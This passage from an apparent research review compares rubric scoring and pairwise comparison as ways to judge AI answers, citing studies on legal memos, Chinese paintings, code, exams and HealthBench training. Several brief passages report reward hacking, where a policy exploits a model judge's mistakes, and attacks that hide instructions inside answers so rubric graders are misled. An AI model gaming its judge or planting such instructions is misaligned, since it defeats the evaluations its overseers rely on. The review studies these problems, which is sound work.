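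Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, judged the answers. For each task, a lawyer received one answer at each level and either scored all three with Harvey's rubric or compared them in all three pairs, with no ties allowed. The lawyer then switched methods for the next task. No lawyer judged the same task both ways, so the study compares the methods across the group and can't show whether a given lawyer's rubric scores would contradict that lawyer's own choices.

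Two companies with an interest in the subject took part, and each has an employee among the authors. Harvey supplied the tasks and rubrics. Snorkel AI, which sells expert data, supported the project and recruited and paid 40 of the lawyers. The other 11 worked pro bono through their firms. The result doesn't obviously favor either company, since the rubrics that did badly were Harvey's.

| | Comparison | Rubric |
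|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, averaged over tasks | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means the order is exactly as intended, and −1 means it is reversed. The win rate is the share of pairs in which a lawyer's choice, or the rubric scores, put the higher level ahead, with tied rubric scores counting as half. Guessing would give a rank correlation of 0 and a win rate of 0.5.

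### Why one gap looks so much larger than the other

Comparison leads by 0.758 on rank correlation but by only 0.127 on win rate. Part of this difference comes from scale, since a correlation has twice the range of a win rate. Much of the rest comes from pooling, because Yang and colleagues combined the judgements of all the lawyers who had used the same method on a task, about 17 per method, before calculating the correlation for that task.

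Pooling votes can turn a modest tendency among individuals into a clear ranking. If 17 lawyers vote independently on a pair and each is right 66.9% of the time, the majority is right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54.2% of the time, the majority is right only about 64% of the time. Pooling therefore widens the gap in accuracy from 13 percentage points to 29.

The pooled results roughly fit this sketch. Comparison put excellent work above intermediate on 97% of tasks, good above intermediate on 93%, and excellent above good on 83%. For the rubric, Yang and colleagues averaged scores instead of counting votes, and the same three orderings held on 57%, 60% and 53% of tasks.

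Ranking only three levels exaggerates the contrast further. Without ties, a ranking of three items can have a correlation of only 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Swapping two neighbouring levels in a perfect order lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5, and a task ranked in reverse cancels out a task ranked perfectly in the average. The rubric's average of 0.150 therefore reflects a mixture of right and wrong orders, and doesn't mean that its scores were 15% accurate.

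In his talk on the study, Yang pointed out that the pooled judgments of people who were right only 51% of the time would approach a correlation of 1 if there were enough of them. Adding lawyers would not fix a rubric that omits what separates the levels, because its average scores would converge on the wrong order. The pooled figure is the relevant one for a law firm that polls its lawyers to choose between two AI tools. Training data usually has only one comparison per pair, so the win rate is a better guide to how much one record is worth.

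### Why the rubrics did poorly

Rubric totals varied widely but had little relation to the answers' intended level. Yang and colleagues also compared answers from different levels one criterion at a time, and about three-quarters of these comparisons were ties. Answers intended to be excellent did better than those intended to be intermediate in 14.1% of the comparisons and worse in 10.5%.

Yang and colleagues closely examined five rubrics and found that 80% of the 84 criteria concerned one of the six dimensions, but most of those concerned completeness. If a criterion only requires a memo to mention the relevant clause, a shallow analysis can meet it as easily as a deep one.

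The differences in this study came from a prompt that named six dimensions and defined each in a sentence. This weakens the argument supporters of comparison could make from the result, that legal quality is hard to list in advance. The study tested only Harvey's rubrics, and a rubric with a graded score for each dimension might have recovered the levels much better. The choice of levels may also have favoured comparison, because Yang and colleagues used comparison, and not a rubric, to check that the levels were distinguishable. GPT-5.4 compared neighbouring levels and preferred the higher one in about two-thirds of pairs.

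Comparison raised the win rate by 0.187 among lawyers with four to seven years' experience but by only 0.050 among those with twenty or more. This also counts somewhat against the idea that comparison lets experts use knowledge they can't put into words, because the most experienced lawyers should then gain the most. The evidence is weak, since the senior group had only seven lawyers, but it fits better with the simpler explanation that comparing is easier than scoring.

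Yang and colleagues repeated the test with eight language models as judges, and all eight recovered the levels better by comparison. GPT-5.4 had a win rate of 0.599 by comparison and 0.427 by rubric, and Claude Opus 4.8 had 0.890 and 0.465. GPT-5.4 did worse by rubric largely because it deducted points for faults such as irrelevant material. Between intermediate and excellent work, its average positive points rose from 9.4 to 10.3, but its average deductions rose from 1.9 to 3.0. Removing the deductions raised the share of tasks on which excellent work outscored intermediate work from 37% to 83%. For the lawyers' scores, the same change raised the share only from 57% to 63%. A developer using GPT-5.4 as the judge could therefore fix much of this rubric reward without collecting any preference data.

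### How much of the advantage is length

Excellent answers were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of the lawyers' comparisons, far more often than the lawyers did. Matching the intended order therefore doesn't prove good legal judgement.

To see how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers and showed them 300 pairs they had already judged, with only the weaker answer replaced. The replacement was a newly generated version, longer than the excellent answer by about as much as the old version had been shorter. For example, if the excellent answer had 2,000 words and the old weaker one 1,200, the new one would have about 2,800. The lawyers had chosen the excellent answer in 70.3% of these pairs when it was longer, but chose it in only 43.7% when it was shorter.

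If being longer helps an answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and the new version differs in no other way that matters, the win rate at equal length is the midpoint, 57.0%. In that case, 13.3 of the original 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%, are associated with length.

As an illustration, we can apply that share to the main result. The overall win rate of 0.669 is 0.169 above chance. Removing 66% of that margin leaves about 0.06, for a win rate of about 0.56, which is close to the rubric's 0.542. The estimate's 95% confidence interval would put the adjusted win rate anywhere from 0.51 to 0.60. The rubric figure has no matching correction, although longer answers have more room both to meet criteria and to incur penalties.

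Once length is set aside, the study no longer supports a large advantage for comparison. This doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased. A longer legal answer may deserve to win because it covers more exceptions, and the generated replacements may have been better or worse for reasons unrelated to length. The lawyers also didn't simply reward length, since they chose the higher level in 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest differences in length and 65.7% of those with the largest.

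Length aside, the study changed both choices in the earlier two-by-two table at once, so it can't separate the effect of comparing answers from the effect of judging without explicit criteria.

### Holding the criteria fixed

Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, changed only the judging format. Their dataset, PPaint, covers 150 Chinese paintings, 50 each of flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures. Five specialists per category, 15 in all, judged every painting in their category in both formats on the same five dimensions: brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. In one format, they scored each painting from 1 to 5 on each dimension. In the other, they saw two paintings at a time and chose a winner or a tie on each dimension, covering 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category.

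The experts agreed more when they compared work than when they rated it. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, averaged 0.795 for preferences and 0.697 for ratings. It was higher for preferences in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and dimension. The experts used the rating scale very differently. One gave an average score of 2.30 and another 3.65, and the share of scores that were either 1 or 5, the extremes of the scale, ranged from 10% to 81% across experts.

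This comparison is not quite even, because an expert's ranking from ratings rests on one score per painting, with many ties, while the ranking from preferences draws on about 24 comparisons per painting. A more even check converts each expert's scores into implied winners and ties on the same 612 pairs. Agreement corrected for chance was then 0.373 for preferences and 0.306 for ratings. Agreement was still higher for preferences in 12 of the 15 combinations, though a five-point scale inevitably creates some of the ties.

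Here too, agreement among the experts doesn't establish accuracy. As a rough check, the researchers compared the rankings with high, medium and low tiers that the experts had set through discussion. Given three paintings, one from each tier, rankings from preferences put them in the right order 92% of the time, and rankings from ratings 86% of the time. The experts always rated first and compared after a two-day rest, so they knew the paintings better when comparing. But they could consult reference paintings while rating, which should have helped the ratings. PPaint suggests that comparison is moderately better than rating for ranking work, even when both use the same explicit dimensions.

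### How ratings anchor the scale

Preferences order the paintings but don't show whether the best one deserves a 5 or a 3. Zhao, Lin and colleagues therefore took the order from the preferences and the scale from a few dependable ratings. For each category and dimension, they chose three to six paintings as anchors. Each anchor was rated about 2, 3 or 4, and the experts agreed closely on its score.

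They then estimated every painting's quality with Elo, the rating system from chess. After each comparison, Elo raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, with a larger change when the result is surprising. After each full pass through the comparisons, they moved the anchors partway back towards their rated levels. Finally, they used an S-shaped curve to convert the results to a range from 1 to 5. A painting that usually beats a level-3 anchor and usually loses to a level-4 anchor gets a score between 3 and 4.

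To test whether the anchors mattered, the researchers repeated the estimate with a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties. With anchors, the two methods' scores differed by an average of 0.157 points on the five-point scale, and their distributions were statistically indistinguishable in all 15 combinations. Without anchors, the average difference was 0.282, and the distributions were statistically indistinguishable in only 8 of the 15. The two methods still ranked the paintings similarly, so the anchors mainly stabilised the scale. The closer agreement with anchors doesn't prove that the scores are correct, because both methods used the same anchors.

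More comparisons would not have supplied the missing scale, so by the definition used here the ratings are more than a patch on the preferences. But PPaint's ratings are 1–5 scores against descriptions of each level, not checklists. Whether a rubric total could also supply the scale depends on the rubric. Harvey's rubrics would have made poor anchors for the legal answers, since they scored excellent work higher than intermediate work on only 57% of tasks.

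### Time

The lawyers needed less than half as long for a comparison as for a rubric score. PPaint's experts took a similar time for each judgement in either format, typically well under a minute, but they spent about 108 hours in total on comparisons and about 7 hours on ratings. Comparisons took longer overall because there were more of them to make: 50 paintings need only 50 ratings from each expert but can form 1,225 pairs.

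*JudgmentBench* avoided this extra work because three answers form only three pairs. At the median times it recorded, comparing every pair among five answers would take about 19 minutes, and scoring all five by rubric would take about 24. With six answers, the two methods would take about the same time, and with more than six, rubrics would be quicker. But a developer doesn't have to compare every pair. In a trial with a model's judgements of the paintings, about half the pairs were enough to reproduce the full ranking almost exactly.

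These figures also leave out the work of writing the rubrics. Experts wrote Harvey's in advance, and other experts reviewed them. That effort is easier to justify if the same rubric will score thousands of answers rather than three.

### When ratings and rankings disagree

An older result appears to show much more disagreement between the formats. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 and pairwise choices for the same answers, from people and from GPT-3.5-Turbo. In both formats, annotators gave an overall judgement, with general guidance to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. The researchers converted the ratings into implied preferences, which disagreed with the direct choices about 60% of the time.

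Most of the disagreement involved ties. Grouping their results by type gives this picture:

| | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Even when both formats picked a winner, people's ratings and rankings picked opposite winners in about a third of pairs. Some of this disagreement is ordinary noise. Bansal and colleagues tested how often one person's choice matched the majority of three others, giving half credit if only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. With the same half credit, the table's figures for people show the two formats agreeing about 63% of the time. People's ratings and rankings therefore conflicted about as much as two sets of rankings did.

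It's also unclear how far the human annotators contradicted themselves. GPT-3.5-Turbo did, since it gave both kinds of judgement. But the discussion of one example refers separately to the annotators who ranked the answers, so other people may have given the ratings. The annotators who ranked the answers preferred one because it was dense with content and found the other dull. In the ratings, the same dense answer was marked down for its density and for departing from the instructions. This suggests that the format can change which qualities people notice, but differences between annotators could also explain it.

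Bansal and colleagues then trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its rankings, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers to new prompts. Human judges assessed the chosen answers against those of a stronger model. When the judges compared answers directly, picking with the ranking-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points over picking at random, and picking with the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When the judges gave ratings instead, the gains were 4.3 points for the ranking-trained model and 5.0 for the rating-trained model. The ranking-trained model's large lead had disappeared, though the remaining 0.7-point difference is too small to mean much. An experiment that trains on both kinds of data but evaluates the results only by comparison may therefore favour preference data.

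## Experiments with language models as judges

Language models make many of the judgements used in training, either by scoring a policy's answers or by labelling preferences in place of people. They are also convenient to experiment on because a model starts afresh with each prompt, whereas a lawyer who has scored three memos with a rubric still remembers them when asked to compare them. Researchers can keep the judge and the answers fixed and change only the instructions, which separates the effect of using criteria from the effect of comparing answers.

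### Criteria with and without comparison

*CriterAlign* makes this separation for code. Its main test set, BigCodeReward, contains requests for programs, such as a web page or a small game. Each request comes with two answers, the results of running them where available, and a human vote for one answer or a tie. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, is an open model that takes images as well as text, and it predicts the vote on 3,785 pairs. A judge that always picked the first answer would be right 45% of the time.

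| How the judge decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Compares the pair, no criteria | 60.4% |
| Checks each answer alone against a basic rubric | 47.5–50.3% |
| Checks each answer alone against a refined rubric | 51.2–55.0% |
| Compares the pair on each criterion of a refined rubric | 61.8% |
| Full method | 66.3% |
| Compares the pair, no criteria, with written guidance | 64.4% |

In the basic method, a model writes criteria for the request and the judge decides whether each answer meets each one. Adding up the verdicts with equal weights predicts 47.5% of the votes, barely more than always picking the first answer. Having a model choose the weights raises this to 49.6%, and having a model make the final choice instead of using a sum raises it to 50.3%. The refined method splits broad criteria into narrower ones and removes those that overlap or conflict, but it predicts at most 55.0% of the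 votes.

Accuracy rises to 61.8% when the judge instead decides which answer meets each criterion better. A model also makes the final choice in this version, whereas the 55.0% came from a weighted sum. That change doesn't explain the gain, because the versions that judged each answer separately and then had a model choose reached only 51.2% and 53.3%. Comparing the answers probably helps because separate yes-or-no verdicts can't show that one web page's menu is much easier to use when both menus work.

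Criteria therefore help a judge that compares answers, but only by 1.4 points over holistic comparison. Holistic comparison, which uses no criteria, still beat every version that scored the answers separately. The order was the same on WebDevJudge, the set of web pages described earlier, where separate scoring reached 61.1%, holistic comparison 65.0%, and the comparative rubric method 68.0%. Both tests somewhat favour comparison, because the human judgements being predicted were also choices between two answers.

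In the full method, when a criterion produces a tie, a model replaces it with up to two finer ones, which brings accuracy to 62.2%. The judge also repeats each criterion-level comparison with the answers in reverse order, and the method discards any verdict that changes. Before this step, the judge favoured the answer shown first in 44.4% of verdicts and the one shown second in 31.5%. Afterwards, the figures were 40.3% and 42.0%.

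The remaining addition is guidance written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model reads one fifth of the data, set aside for this purpose, compares the human votes with the judge's verdicts and reasons, and describes what people care about that the judge tends to miss. Giving this guidance to the holistic judge raises its score from 60.4% to 64.4% without any rubric. The full method reaches 66.3%, so using rubrics adds about two points. Much of the improvement therefore came from preference data, converted into written guidance.

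In one example that *CriterAlign* examines in detail, a good verdict rests on poor criteria. The request was for a program that draws Rule 30, a pattern in which each cell in a row switches on or off according to its own state and its two neighbours'. The holistic judge chose the simpler program, while the full method chose the other one, citing its colours, legibility and handling of the edges. But the simpler program, as printed, gets three of the eight possible neighbour patterns wrong, so it draws a single diagonal line instead of a branching triangle. None of the five criteria reported for the example covers whether the program implements the right rule, and one is used to credit the winner for adjustable settings that neither program has. Checking the output against a correct drawing would have been enough to decide between the programs.

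### Differences that shouldn't count

Comparing two answers makes a judge more sensitive to any difference between them, including differences that shouldn't matter. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* with answers from MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions. They recorded which answer in each pair was preferred by four open models, two Llama and two Qwen. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to leave its facts and errors unchanged. The judges switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when they compared the pair directly, but only about 9% of the time when they rated each answer separately from 1 to 7.

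A judge that gave nearly every answer a 5 would also rarely switch, so the lower figure could reflect insensitivity. Another of their experiments makes this less likely. Judges assessed only whether answers to 400 prompts followed formatting rules that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. When both answers followed all the rules, separate ratings tied in 85–93% of cases, depending on the model. Judges comparing the same answers called a tie in only 2–7% of cases, although the prompt offered that option.

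Tripathi and colleagues then made one answer break some of the rules. The judges usually identified the better answer in both formats. When the worse answer also sounded assertive, comparison became much less accurate, especially if that answer broke only one or two rules, while rating each answer separately stayed about as accurate as before.

This sensitivity helped in the earlier best-of-N study, where the judge gave many pairs equal scores but usually picked the better answer when it compared them. Whether a small difference is worth noticing depends on the task. Tone is irrelevant to formatting rules, but a more confident or courteous answer to an open-ended MT-Bench question may be a little better, so not every switch was a mistake. The absolute arm also used a single rating, so the experiment doesn't test a rubric with separate items.

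Absolute scoring is not safer than pairwise judging against every kind of manipulation. *SoK* cites work in which pairwise judging resisted all-purpose adversarial phrases better than absolute scoring did. It also cites a test of rubric-based graders in which attacks that hid instructions inside an answer succeeded 56.9% of the time.

Tripathi and colleagues also measured the inconsistencies that theory allows. The smaller of two Llama 3 models preferred A to B and B to C but failed to prefer A to C in 10.8% of cases, and the larger did so in 7.6%. When the models ranked three answers at once, replacing the third reversed the order of the other two in 7–17% of cases. A reward based on such rankings can therefore change even when the answer being rewarded stays the same.

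### Grading with an answer key

The strongest results for rubrics come from exam marking. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams, in subjects from physics to Chinese. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each answered the questions at three levels of reasoning effort, producing six sets of answers. The same six combinations of model and effort level then graded every set three times. They also graded a blank sheet and a sheet of official answers. The blank sheet always received zero, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks.

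Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, while differences between the models judging them explained 0.2%. Running one model at higher effort raised the marks its own answers received by 14 percentage points, but changed the average mark it gave as a judge by less than one point. More expensive models did not grade more consistently. Developers who use rubrics as a reward need very large numbers of gradings, so using cheaper judges could save them a lot of money.

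Lin then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. The measure of agreement is the share of variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges.

| What the judge sees besides the question and answer | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Official answer, where one exists, with criteria and levels | 0.880 |
| Official answer, where one exists | 0.888 |
| Nothing | 0.628 |

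Despite the paper's title, the experiment mainly shows that grading needs an answer key. The criteria made no measurable difference once the judge had the official answer. Without it, scores rose by 7 percentage points and more careful reasoning began to matter. The judges could tell good answers from bad on a mathematics question they could solve, but on questions they could check only against the key, the gap between the writers shrank to about a third of its size.

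That limits what the experiment can show about non-verifiable tasks. The judges scored the six writers' essays within 4 percentage points of each other, whether they had no guidance or up to 26 defined levels. The essays may have been equally good, or the judges may have missed the differences. Lin had no human markers to determine which.

Lin also looked for bias towards longer answers and towards a judge's own model family. Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But Claude's answers were on average 2.3 times as long as GPT's, and the two families' average scores were within one percentage point of each other. Lin concludes that longer answers scored higher because they were more complete. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because with only two families, a small bias towards length could have offset a small difference in quality.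 Judges from each family scored the two families' answers almost equally, so they showed no sign of favouring their own.

*CriterAlign* and Lin's study disagree less than they seem to. The exam rubrics came from official sources and usually included a correct answer, while a model wrote the code criteria from the request and the two programs. Lin's study also measures whether judges agree with each other, while *CriterAlign* measures whether a judge agrees with people, who may care about things the criteria leave out.

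Legal exams fall between the two because they have an expected solution but leave room for argument. *SoK* reports a study in which GPT-5 graded German students' work. Giving it both a sample solution and the examiners' grading scheme raised its agreement with human graders from 0.31 to 0.60 on criminal law and from 0.58 to 0.91 on public law, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The scheme helped more than the solution did, the reverse of Lin's finding. A scheme records how much examiners value each step, which a sample solution doesn't show. The result is fragile, since the public-law set had only 16 exam scripts and the same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less with the graders.

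A model judge can grade badly even when it has a full set of criteria and a correct analysis. *SoK* describes a Polish study in which a model judge with both gave three model-written legal judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examining committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Close agreement among model judges would not have exposed this problem.

### Putting comparisons on a common scale

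If comparison orders answers finely and criteria provide a fixed standard, a judge could combine the two. Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) did this for web and document search in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*. They work at Cohere, which sells models that rank search results. A benchmark for such models needs a measure of how relevant each document is to each query. Comparing documents for one query gives a detailed order, but the resulting scores can't be compared with those for another query.

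Their method begins with a tournament. Each query has about 150 candidate documents, which a model judge scores ten at a time, from −5 to +5. The method keeps only the differences between scores in the same group of ten, converts them into probabilities that one document beats another, and fits a Bradley–Terry score for each document. On two sets of benchmarks, the judge scored each document about 14 times on average, counting repeats of the same group in reverse order.

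The judge then answers five yes-or-no questions about every document, in roughly increasing order of strictness:

- Is its topic related to the query?
- Does it contain specific, useful information?
- Does it discuss the particular person, thing or detail in the query?
- Does it directly answer the main question?
- Does it treat the topic in depth?

The last step combines the two with item response theory, a method from exam statistics that estimates a candidate's ability and a question's difficulty together. Here the documents are the candidates and the criteria are the exam questions:

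P(document passes criterion c) = σ(γ꜀(τθ + α − β꜀))

The document's tournament score is θ. The criterion's difficulty is β꜀, and γ꜀ measures how sharply the criterion separates better documents from worse ones. Both are the same for all queries. Each query has its own α, which shifts its tournament scores up or down, and its own positive τ, which stretches or compresses them. The calibrated score is τθ + α.

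The best documents for two queries can both have a tournament score of 3 even if one is much more relevant to its query than the other. On one set of benchmarks, the fitted difficulty was −2.57 for being on topic and 0.71 for directly answering the question. If the first document has an even chance of passing the direct-answer test, its calibrated score is 0.71, while a second document with only an even chance of being on topic scores −2.57.

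To test the scores, Schmidt and colleagues had 46 people grade 2,268 documents without seeing the model's judgements. Across queries, the correlation between the average score and the average human grade rose from 0.538 for tournament scores to 0.795 after calibration. This improvement is only in how queries compare with each other. Because τ is always positive, calibration can't change the order of documents for a single query, so the rubric can't correct mistakes in the tournament's ranking.

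The missing scale had to come from outside the comparisons. Standardising the tournament scores to give every query the same average and spread made them match human grades less well. The fitted τ also varied about threefold between queries, though some of that variation is estimation error. The same gap in Bradley–Terry scores could therefore represent roughly three times as much relevance for one query as for another. For paintings, PPaint's anchor ratings similarly supplied a scale from outside the comparisons.

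The tournament adds detail that the five criteria lack, because scoring documents by the share of criteria they pass leaves many tied. Schmidt and colleagues showed three other model judges each method's top ten documents, and the judges chose the tournament's list for 81–99% of the queries on which they had a preference. They didn't repeat that test with people. The human grades also favour calibration somewhat, since the annotators answered four questions worded much like the rubric's.

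Schmidt and colleagues suggest using a calibrated score as a training reward. This faces two obstacles. First, the method links queries through criteria that apply to all of them, but many training rubrics are written for a single prompt and may share no criteria with other rubrics. Second, if τθ + α were the reward, the full GRPO formula would undo the calibration, because subtracting the group's average removes α and dividing by the standard deviation removes τ. They propose a nonlinear version of the score that runs from 0 to 1, which would preserve some of the information.

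### Reasons and lasting grades

*SoK* objects to bare preferences because they give neither reasons nor a lasting grade. The objection is partly legal, since German examination law entitles a candidate to the essential reasons for a mark. *SoK* therefore finds comparison better suited to leaderboards than to exams.

Rubric calibration partly answers this objection. A document's calibrated score has a meaning apart from its rank, and the five verdicts roughly explain where the document stands, but not why it beat another with the same verdicts. The lack of reasons makes less difference to training the policy, which receives only a number, than to a developer trying to find out why the reward favours bad answers.

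*SoK* objects to preferences without reasons, not to comparison itself. It cites a study of 205 student scripts from four American law exams. With the professor's rubric, GPT-5's grades correlated with the professor's at 0.78 to 0.93, compared with 0.66 to 0.80 with a plain prompt. Using the rubric to compare scripts with each other gave no further improvement. For code, by contrast, the same rubric method was worse than no rubric until the judge compared programs with each other. The human judgements used as the standard probably explain much of this difference, since the judge did well in both cases when it used the same format as the humans. People had chosen between two programs, whereas professors had assigned grades, presumably with their own rubrics in mind.

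### From judging to training

All these experiments test judges on existing answers. During training, the policy shifts towards whatever the judge rewards, so more of its answers exploit the judge's mistakes. In one set of runs in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the share of answers to unseen problems that a model judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, but the policy's most likely answers did not become detectably more accurate.

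A judge with high average accuracy can also do poorly on the comparisons that matter most in GRPO, which are between several answers from one policy. These answers tend to resemble each other more than answers from two different models do, so a judge that predicts most votes between strong and weak models can still be of little help in ranking them. Xie and colleagues therefore also assessed a small rubric judge by the policy it was used to train. People preferred that policy's answers to the original model's in 72 of 100 blind comparisons.

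## Training experiments: models trained on each kind of data

A judge that predicts people's choices accurately can still be a poor source of rewards. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a leading reward model, picked the preferred answer in 89.9% of hard chat examples, compared with 80.7% for a method that scored answers against checklists. But in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues found that training with Skywork made a model worse at following instructions with several constraints, while training with checklists made it better.

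The best test of either kind of data is therefore how well a policy trained on it performs. Ideally, researchers would train one copy of a model on rubrics and another on preferences, with the same prompts, training algorithm and annotation budget. The main published experiments each meet only some of these conditions. They also test the trained policies differently, which matters because the most popular tests are themselves rubrics or comparisons.

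### HealthBench and Arena-Hard

Much of the evidence for rubrics comes from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations. According to *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025), 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. Some criteria add points for what a good answer should contain, and others subtract points for faults. GPT-4.1 judges whether an answer meets each criterion, according to *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026).

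The score is the points earned divided by the highest possible total. Suppose a conversation has two positive criteria, worth 5 and 3 points, and one fault worth −4. An answer that meets both criteria but has the fault earns 4 out of 8 points, or 50%. A policy's overall score is its average across conversations, on a scale from 0 to 100.

In Arena-Hard, a model judge writes a detailed comparison of the policy's answer and a fixed reference model's answer, then picks the better one (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025, *HelpSteer2-Preference*). The score reflects how often the policy wins. AlpacaEval, another common benchmark, uses the same approach.

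A policy trained on rubrics learns to cover the items that rubric writers tend to list. HealthBench counts such items, so this habit raises the score whether or not readers value it. A policy trained on comparisons may learn whatever makes an answer win side by side, including length. Bansal and colleagues found that a reward model trained on rankings lost its lead when people gave ratings instead of choices, so the evaluation method can change the conclusion.

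The overlap is even closer when the training prompts come from the benchmark. *Rubricon* (2026) splits 1,704 HealthBench prompts into 1,204 for training and 500 for testing, and *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) trains on 4,000 of the conversations and tests on the other 1,000. *MetaRubric* (2026) trains on the physicians' own criteria and tests on HealthBench's hardest subset. Keeping the test prompts separate stops the policy from memorising them, but the policy can still learn what these physicians usually award points for. These experiments can show that one rubric method beats another, but they provide little evidence about how rubrics compare with preferences.

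### Rubrics against single ratings

In their main training experiments, Gunjal and colleagues used prompts from outside HealthBench. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about 20,000 science prompts. Each prompt had a reference answer. GPT-4o used these answers to write a rubric for each medical prompt, and o3-mini did the same for the science prompts. The rubrics averaged 7.5 criteria, each labeled essential, important, optional or pitfall.

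One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 mEq, but the reference answer advises starting with about 150 mEq to avoid overcorrection. The rubric awards 5 points for applying the formula and another 5 for recommending about 150 mEq. This rubric is largely an answer key. In Lin's study of exam marking, the answer key accounted for most of the benefit.

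Gunjal and colleagues tried both of the rubric rewards described earlier. What they call the explicit method uses the weighted share of criteria met, with weights of 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. The implicit method uses a single rating from a judge that is given the rubric. As baselines, they had the judge give the same kind of rating without the rubric, once with the reference answer and once without it. The judge was gpt-4o-mini, both in training and on HealthBench.

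The implicit method did best overall. Compared with ratings given without a rubric or reference answer, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The ICLR 2026 version of the paper also reports these relative gains. The gains over ratings given with a reference answer were small. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

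GPQA-Diamond is scored with neither rubrics nor comparisons, so the improvement there suggests that the policy learned more than how to satisfy checklists. But every reward that Gunjal and colleagues test against rubrics is a rating. They criticise reward models trained on preferences but did not train a policy with one, so their results concern the value of explicit criteria for judging single answers and leave open whether rubrics beat comparisons.

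A second set of runs shows where the gain comes from. In these runs, Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. In all four conditions below, the judge gave a single rating.

| HealthBench score after training | No reference answer | Reference answer used |
|---|---|---|
| Rating without a rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rating with a model-written rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

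Adding a rubric raised the score by 8.1 points without a reference answer, but by only 4.2 points with one. Much of the information in a rubric therefore seems to be in a good reference answer too. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly beats rating with a reference, but it scored 32.0% against 31.7%, which is practically a tie.

Rubrics could also help because a stronger model wrote them, passing on knowledge that the judge lacks. Gunjal and colleagues' results count against this as the main explanation. They had different models write rubrics without references, for a slightly larger set of prompts. Training with rubrics by GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, compared with 32.7% for rubrics by gpt-4o-mini, the same model as the judge, and 31.9% for rubrics by the much smaller Qwen-7B-Instruct. All three scores are well above the 23.9% for ratings alone.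 Fixing the criteria in advance may help because the judge then checks every answer to a prompt for the same things. But HealthBench also scores by criteria, so some of the benefit may be specific to that test.

The results from the physicians' own rubrics are a check on that worry. If matching the test's format and authors mattered most, training on these rubrics should have worked best, but it gave 34.8%, slightly below the 35.9% from model-written rubrics based on references. Differences this small mean little, because two apparently similar set-ups with o3-mini rubrics and references scored 35.9% and 37.2% in separate ablations. Removing the importance labels didn't hurt, giving 38.8% compared with 37.2% for the full rubrics.

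Scale AI, which published the study, sells training data, so it has a commercial interest in how developers see different kinds of data. It is not obvious which kind the company would want to favor, since it also collected the preferences in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, and the best-performing rubrics in its study came from a model rather than the human experts whose work it sells.

### Checklists turned into preference pairs

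Viswanathan and colleagues compared criteria with reward models as ways to label preference pairs. Every policy in the comparison learned from these pairs, so the experiment did not test rubric data against preference data, although the paper's title suggests it did.

The researchers took 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each instruction, small models wrote answers of varying quality, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote a checklist of the ways they could fail, with a weight for each item. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model being trained, then wrote two answers to each instruction. The 72B model scored each answer 25 times on every item, from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. For items that a program could check, such as whether a text contains a given word, they included the program's result in the average.

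The researchers labelled the answer with the higher weighted total "chosen" and the other "rejected". They kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained on them with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The training data therefore recorded which answer had the higher total, but not the item scores. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) similarly uses a rubric-guided judge to label pairs for DPO, while *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) does the reverse and learns rubrics from preference pairs.

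For the baselines, Viswanathan and colleagues replaced the checklist scores with scores from two existing reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, or with an overall score from the same 72B model without a checklist.

| Source of the pair labels | IFEval | FollowBench | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
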